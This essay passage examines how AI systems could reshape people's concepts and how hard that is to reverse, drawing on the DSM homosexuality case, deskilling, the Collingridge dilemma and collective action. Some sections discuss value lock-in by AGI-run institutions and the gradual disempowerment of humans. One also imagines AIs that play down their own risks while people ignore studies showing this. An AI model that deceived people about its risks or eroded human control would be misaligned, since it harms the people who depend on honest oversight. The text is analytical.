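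Wood had a strong sign that something was wrong, but no words for it that the office would accept. Her answer, "personal reasons", fitted the office's categories, so an auditor who read a thousand files with that answer could not have told that some of the women had left for the same reason.

Fricker originally held that Wood could not make sense of the experience. Clanchy notes that several philosophers doubt this, since Wood chose to take her story to a feminist group. If they are right, a person can understand a problem well and still fail to get it corrected because the institution has no category for it. Teaching the person new words would not help much unless the institution adopted them too.

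Nobody had yet coined the term that Wood needed. AI might cause a different kind of loss: people could stop using a suitable word they already have, or keep using it after its meaning has changed. Researchers have not yet found either change in people's concepts.

### Why an obedient AI may not help

AI safety researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. This is valuable, but it concerns what the system does when somebody corrects it.

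Suppose the care service's software accepts every correction, and one of its clients is the widow whose visitors never let her talk about her husband. She feels that something is missing, but the complaint form only offers more calls, fewer calls or calls at a different time. She asks for more and the software arranges them, but she still doesn't get to talk about her husband. If she has come to judge her own loneliness by the number of calls, she may not complain at all. In either case, the staff could still switch the software off but would see no reason to.

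A language model could do better than a form. The widow could describe an ordinary week, and the model might suggest that she feels unheard rather than lonely. Chatbots tend to offer such alternatives only when asked, so developers might have to train them to do it unprompted.

Wood and the others in Farley's group discovered that they shared a problem because they told one another about it. Conversations with a chatbot would still lack that exchange. If a thousand widows each describe the same kind of week to a chatbot, each may conclude that the trouble is hers alone. The company that runs the chatbot could find the pattern only if it searched its records.

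### Losing the ability to go back

People may be able to say what is wrong but no longer have the skill to work in the old way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case in 2025, from four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall. But if the doctors' skill did decline, a hospital that stopped using the AI would at first do worse than it had before adopting it, and its managers could easily take this as proof that they needed the AI.

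Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that the person can still object, because objecting takes time, information and a reason to disagree. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that a supervisor with too many cases may simply approve what the machine proposes, after the machine has also framed the decision and supplied the alternatives.

Timing is also a problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change while it is new, when people can't yet foresee its harmful effects, but slow and expensive to change by the time they see those effects. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car, which early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Its members could not reasonably have foreseen suburbs built around driving.

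Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily, rather than try to forecast better. For AI, this would favour a hospital whose staff can still read its records without the model over one whose staff can't, even if the second is slightly more efficient today.

### How psychiatrists dropped a diagnosis

People outside an institution have corrected one of its powerful categories before. The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, published in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". The second edition, in 1968, moved it to "sexual deviation". In December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove it.

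The evidence against diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder came from studies of people who were not psychiatric patients. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) explains that clinicians had generalised from patients who sought their help, while some other theories relied on studies of prisoners. Alfred Kinsey and his collaborators instead surveyed thousands of people in the general population and found homosexuality to be more common than psychiatrists believed. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men.

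Psychiatrists mostly ignored this research for years. Some gay organisations also accepted the illness model, because it seemed kinder than treating homosexuality as immoral. Others blamed the diagnosis for much of the stigma they faced. They brought the research to the association's attention and disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association responded with panels at which the activists Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings explained what the diagnosis did to people. John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, joined them in 1972, in disguise because he feared for his career.

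*The removal of Pluto from the class of planets* compares the decision with astronomers' reclassification of Pluto. It attributes the decision to these protests and the scientific debate they started, not to a single discovery. During the debate, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer reviewed the other disorders in the manual and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function. Homosexuality did not, so under this definition it was not a disorder. Opponents of the change demanded a referendum, and 58 per cent of the about 10,000 members who voted upheld the trustees' decision.

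The correction was still incomplete, because the manual gained a new diagnosis for people who were distressed by their homosexuality and wanted to change. A later edition renamed it. Critics asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race should also count as mentally ill. The association removed the renamed diagnosis in 1987.

Activists had the signal in Hooker's and Kinsey's data. They also had the words. Drescher traces the idea of homosexuality as a normal variation to nineteenth-century campaigners, one of whom coined the word "homosexual" in a pamphlet against a Prussian law. And they had the means, because the diagnosis was in a list published by an organisation with committees, votes and an annual meeting that people could disrupt.

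A category that exists only as a model's learned preference has no published entry to remove. If nearly everyone used the AI, few people would live outside the system that classified them, as Hooker's volunteers did. The activists had both a published entry to challenge and evidence from people outside the system, and they still didn't succeed until more than a decade after Hooker's study.

### Could a mistake last for centuries?

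Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about changes that nobody could reverse. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that causes one set of values to persist for an extremely long time. He wants people to keep their options open because every past generation has held some moral views that later generations found appalling.

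Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, provided that no rival was strong enough to disrupt it. In the past, values changed because rulers died, successors disagreed and documents needed interpreting. An AGI-run institution could avoid these problems by storing its goals digitally, correcting copying errors and keeping copies in many places. If a new situation made the meaning of a goal unclear, it could run an old copy of an AI and ask.

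The argument is that lock-in is technically feasible, which doesn't mean it will happen. *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in its author's series on why this century may matter more than any other, and calls the series' main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Copying a goal perfectly would stop its meaning from drifting later, but it would also preserve any mistake already in it. For example, if an institution fixed its goals after a model had changed people's idea of loneliness, it would preserve the changed idea. The worry about categories is a reason to check what a goal's words mean before making them permanent, though it doesn't make extreme lock-in more likely.

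*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without such an institution. They argue that governments, companies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, voters and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could slowly stop responding to what people want. Changes in one area would also make it harder to resist in the others. For instance, a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen when they object to its categories.

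*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes in reply, argues that people could understand a gradual problem as it developed and respond with better tools than they have now, including AI. It also argues that even if AI produces most culture, people with money will still decide what to consume. People whom AI exploits will, on this view, visibly do badly, so others will copy those who are flourishing.

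This is a good reply where people can see who is flourishing, but it is less convincing if the change affects how they judge flourishing. Neighbours who judge by the number of calls would think the widow was doing well and might copy her. The notes themselves call the argument about culture less than conclusive, and then describe a hypothetical world in which most people prefer AIs that play down the risks, and ignore rigorous studies showing that these AIs do so.

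In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have organised against disruptive technologies before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, so a single worldwide outcome is unlikely.

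The evidence supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but not that they will resist every change. Workers who lose their jobs know it and know roughly whom to blame, whereas nobody loses a wage when the meaning of "lonely" changes. Jedlička also grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and argues that early choices about an AI's training may leave lasting traces in its successors. Differences between countries may be more useful than protest, because people in one country could notice that people in another still draw a distinction that their own country has lost.

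### Keeping something to compare with

The most reliable way to notice the change is to compare people who use the system with a group that doesn't. Hooker's volunteers were one such group, as were the princely states where the Punjab land law did not apply. An organisation could introduce an AI in some towns a few years before others, or switch it off on certain days. Staff who regularly worked without it would also keep their skills.

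The main drawback is that some people go without a tool that might help them. The comparison also becomes less reliable with time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that an experiment on one group of users can measure a platform's effect on everyone only if users do not influence one another. That is a fair assumption for clicks over a short period, because people rarely see each other's clicks, but a poor one for ideas over several years. Suppose the care service adds 20 percentage points to the share of people who judge loneliness by the number of calls, and people elsewhere pick up the idea from relatives and newspapers, which adds 10 points to their share. A comparison would show an effect of only 10 points. Comparing whole towns reduces this problem, since most people talk more to their neighbours than to strangers, but it requires more participants.

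Archives avoid the problem of mutual influence because they record what people did before the system arrived. Abdulhai and colleagues could show how far language models' revisions of student essays departed from the students' own revisions only because somebody had kept essays from 2021. Such material is cheap to store, but having people judge it again costs more.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno object that archives, filters and newly commissioned human writing can keep a training set clean, but can't make people's behaviour independent again if AI has already shaped it.

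They are right about new data, as Wei and colleagues' model also suggests. The objection is weaker for old data, which stay independent of AI's influence. But old data go out of date. An archive from 2021 can't show how people untouched by AI would have thought about a problem that arose in 2030. It also preserves old prejudices, so developers should use it to detect change, not as a standard that people must return to.

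Both measures also face Collingridge's dilemma. Once a system is in use, nobody can go back and collect records from before it arrived, or easily find people who have never used it, so an organisation has to pay for both measures before it knows whether it will need them.

### Keeping the words and revising the list

A free-text note beside each label could preserve evidence that the label leaves out. Wood may not have had a name for what the professor had done, but she could later describe it to Farley's group. If the benefits office had kept such accounts, someone reading them might have noticed how often women described the same thing. Indian census officials did something similar when they printed two names for a caste.

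Notes take time to write and read, and they help only if they are in people's own words, because an AI's draft may repeat the categories the notes are supposed to test. AI can search a million notes for cases that fit badly, but it may miss distinctions it doesn't make itself, so people should also read a random sample. Notes can also reduce privacy. Clanchy argues that people sometimes have an interest in others not understanding their experiences, and a client may prefer a bare score to a file that describes her marriage.

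Someone must then be able to change the list. With scheduled revision, critics know when and to whom they can object, and a committee must decide whether to keep each category. The psychiatric manual's revisions had mixed results. The 1987 revision removed the last diagnosis specific to homosexuality. But the 1968 revision, a decade after Hooker's study, had only moved homosexuality to another heading, and the decisive change came between editions, after protests. Revision is likely to work better if the committee includes people the categories describe and considers evidence from outside the system.

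Each revision makes statistics harder to compare over time, and staff have to learn the new codes. Recording a sample of cases under both the old and new lists for a year would make the comparison easier. Before anyone could revise a model's learned preferences, auditors would have to work out what the model rewards, as Pagan and colleagues did with cover letters, and write it down so that people could dispute it.

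### Competing models

Competition between models could help people notice the change and reverse it. If two models disagree about whether a client is lonely, somebody has a reason to look at the case, and a dissatisfied client can switch models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno predict, as a hypothesis to test, that people's decisions will become most alike when a few companies dominate, their models give similar advice and users have little access to other expertise. But existing models may already be too alike for competition to help much.

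Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list personalisation among the things that could keep people's decisions varied, but it also tends to increase a company's performative power. A personalised system might keep its users different from one another while influencing each of them more strongly, and a study that measured only variety would not detect that influence.

Real variety also has drawbacks. Hospitals whose models use different categories will find it harder to share records. And some differences between models reflect pressure from governments, as when Chinese models do not answer questions about politically sensitive subjects.

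### What users can do together

Users can sometimes teach a model a distinction by coordinating the data they give it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a theorem about this kind of algorithmic collective action. Suppose a fraction α (alpha) of a service's users add the same signal to their data, such as an unusual phrase, and attach the same label to it. The company then trains the best possible classifier on everyone's data. The group succeeds if the classifier gives that label to a new case containing the signal. Its probability of success, S, satisfies

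S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)·ξ

where ξ (xi) is how often the signal would occur anyway. The reason is that the classifier learns from every case containing the signal. If the group supplies most of them, its label wins.

Suppose some clients of the care service add the phrase "nobody to tell" to their yearly answers and say that they are lonely. If the phrase would otherwise occur in one answer in a thousand, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 90 per cent when 1 per cent of clients take part, but almost nothing when only 0.1 per cent do. If the phrase already occurred in one answer in ten, half of all clients would have to take part for the same guarantee. Small groups therefore do best with rare signals. A newly coined term, as "sexual harassment" was in 1975, is rare by definition, so the theorem is encouraging for groups like Farley's, but much less so for people who want to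 restore an older meaning of a common word.

The group also benefits only if the prediction affects its members' outcomes. Let β (beta) be the amount by which a favourable prediction raises a person's outcome, such as the extra income a musician earns when a platform promotes a song. If members lose nothing by adding the signal, their average gain is at least S(α)·β. People therefore have most to gain from acting together where the model's predictions affect them most.

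The theorem assumes that the company trains on the group's data, but a company that noticed the campaign could filter that data out. Its simplest form also assumes that members can choose their labels, which in this example might require some contented clients to say that they are lonely. Other versions cover groups that can't change labels, but their guarantees are weaker. Spammers can use the same method. And people can use collective action to correct the problem only after they have noticed it and agreed on a phrase.

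### Leaving without giving a reason

Most of these remedies help people explain what is wrong. Clanchy suggests it is sometimes better to remove the need to explain. If New York had paid everyone a generous basic income, Wood could have left her job without making an official understand why.

An organisation that uses AI could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by letting people ask for a human to handle their case without saying why. The widow could then leave the software's schedule even if she had no word for what was missing. The organisation would have to pay for enough trained staff, but they would also preserve the skills it would need if it ever gave up the system. Some people would use the option for trivial reasons, but many people leaving at once would still be a sign of a problem, particularly if they had something in common, such as having recently been widowed. The organisation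 would then have to ask them why they left and let them answer in their own words.
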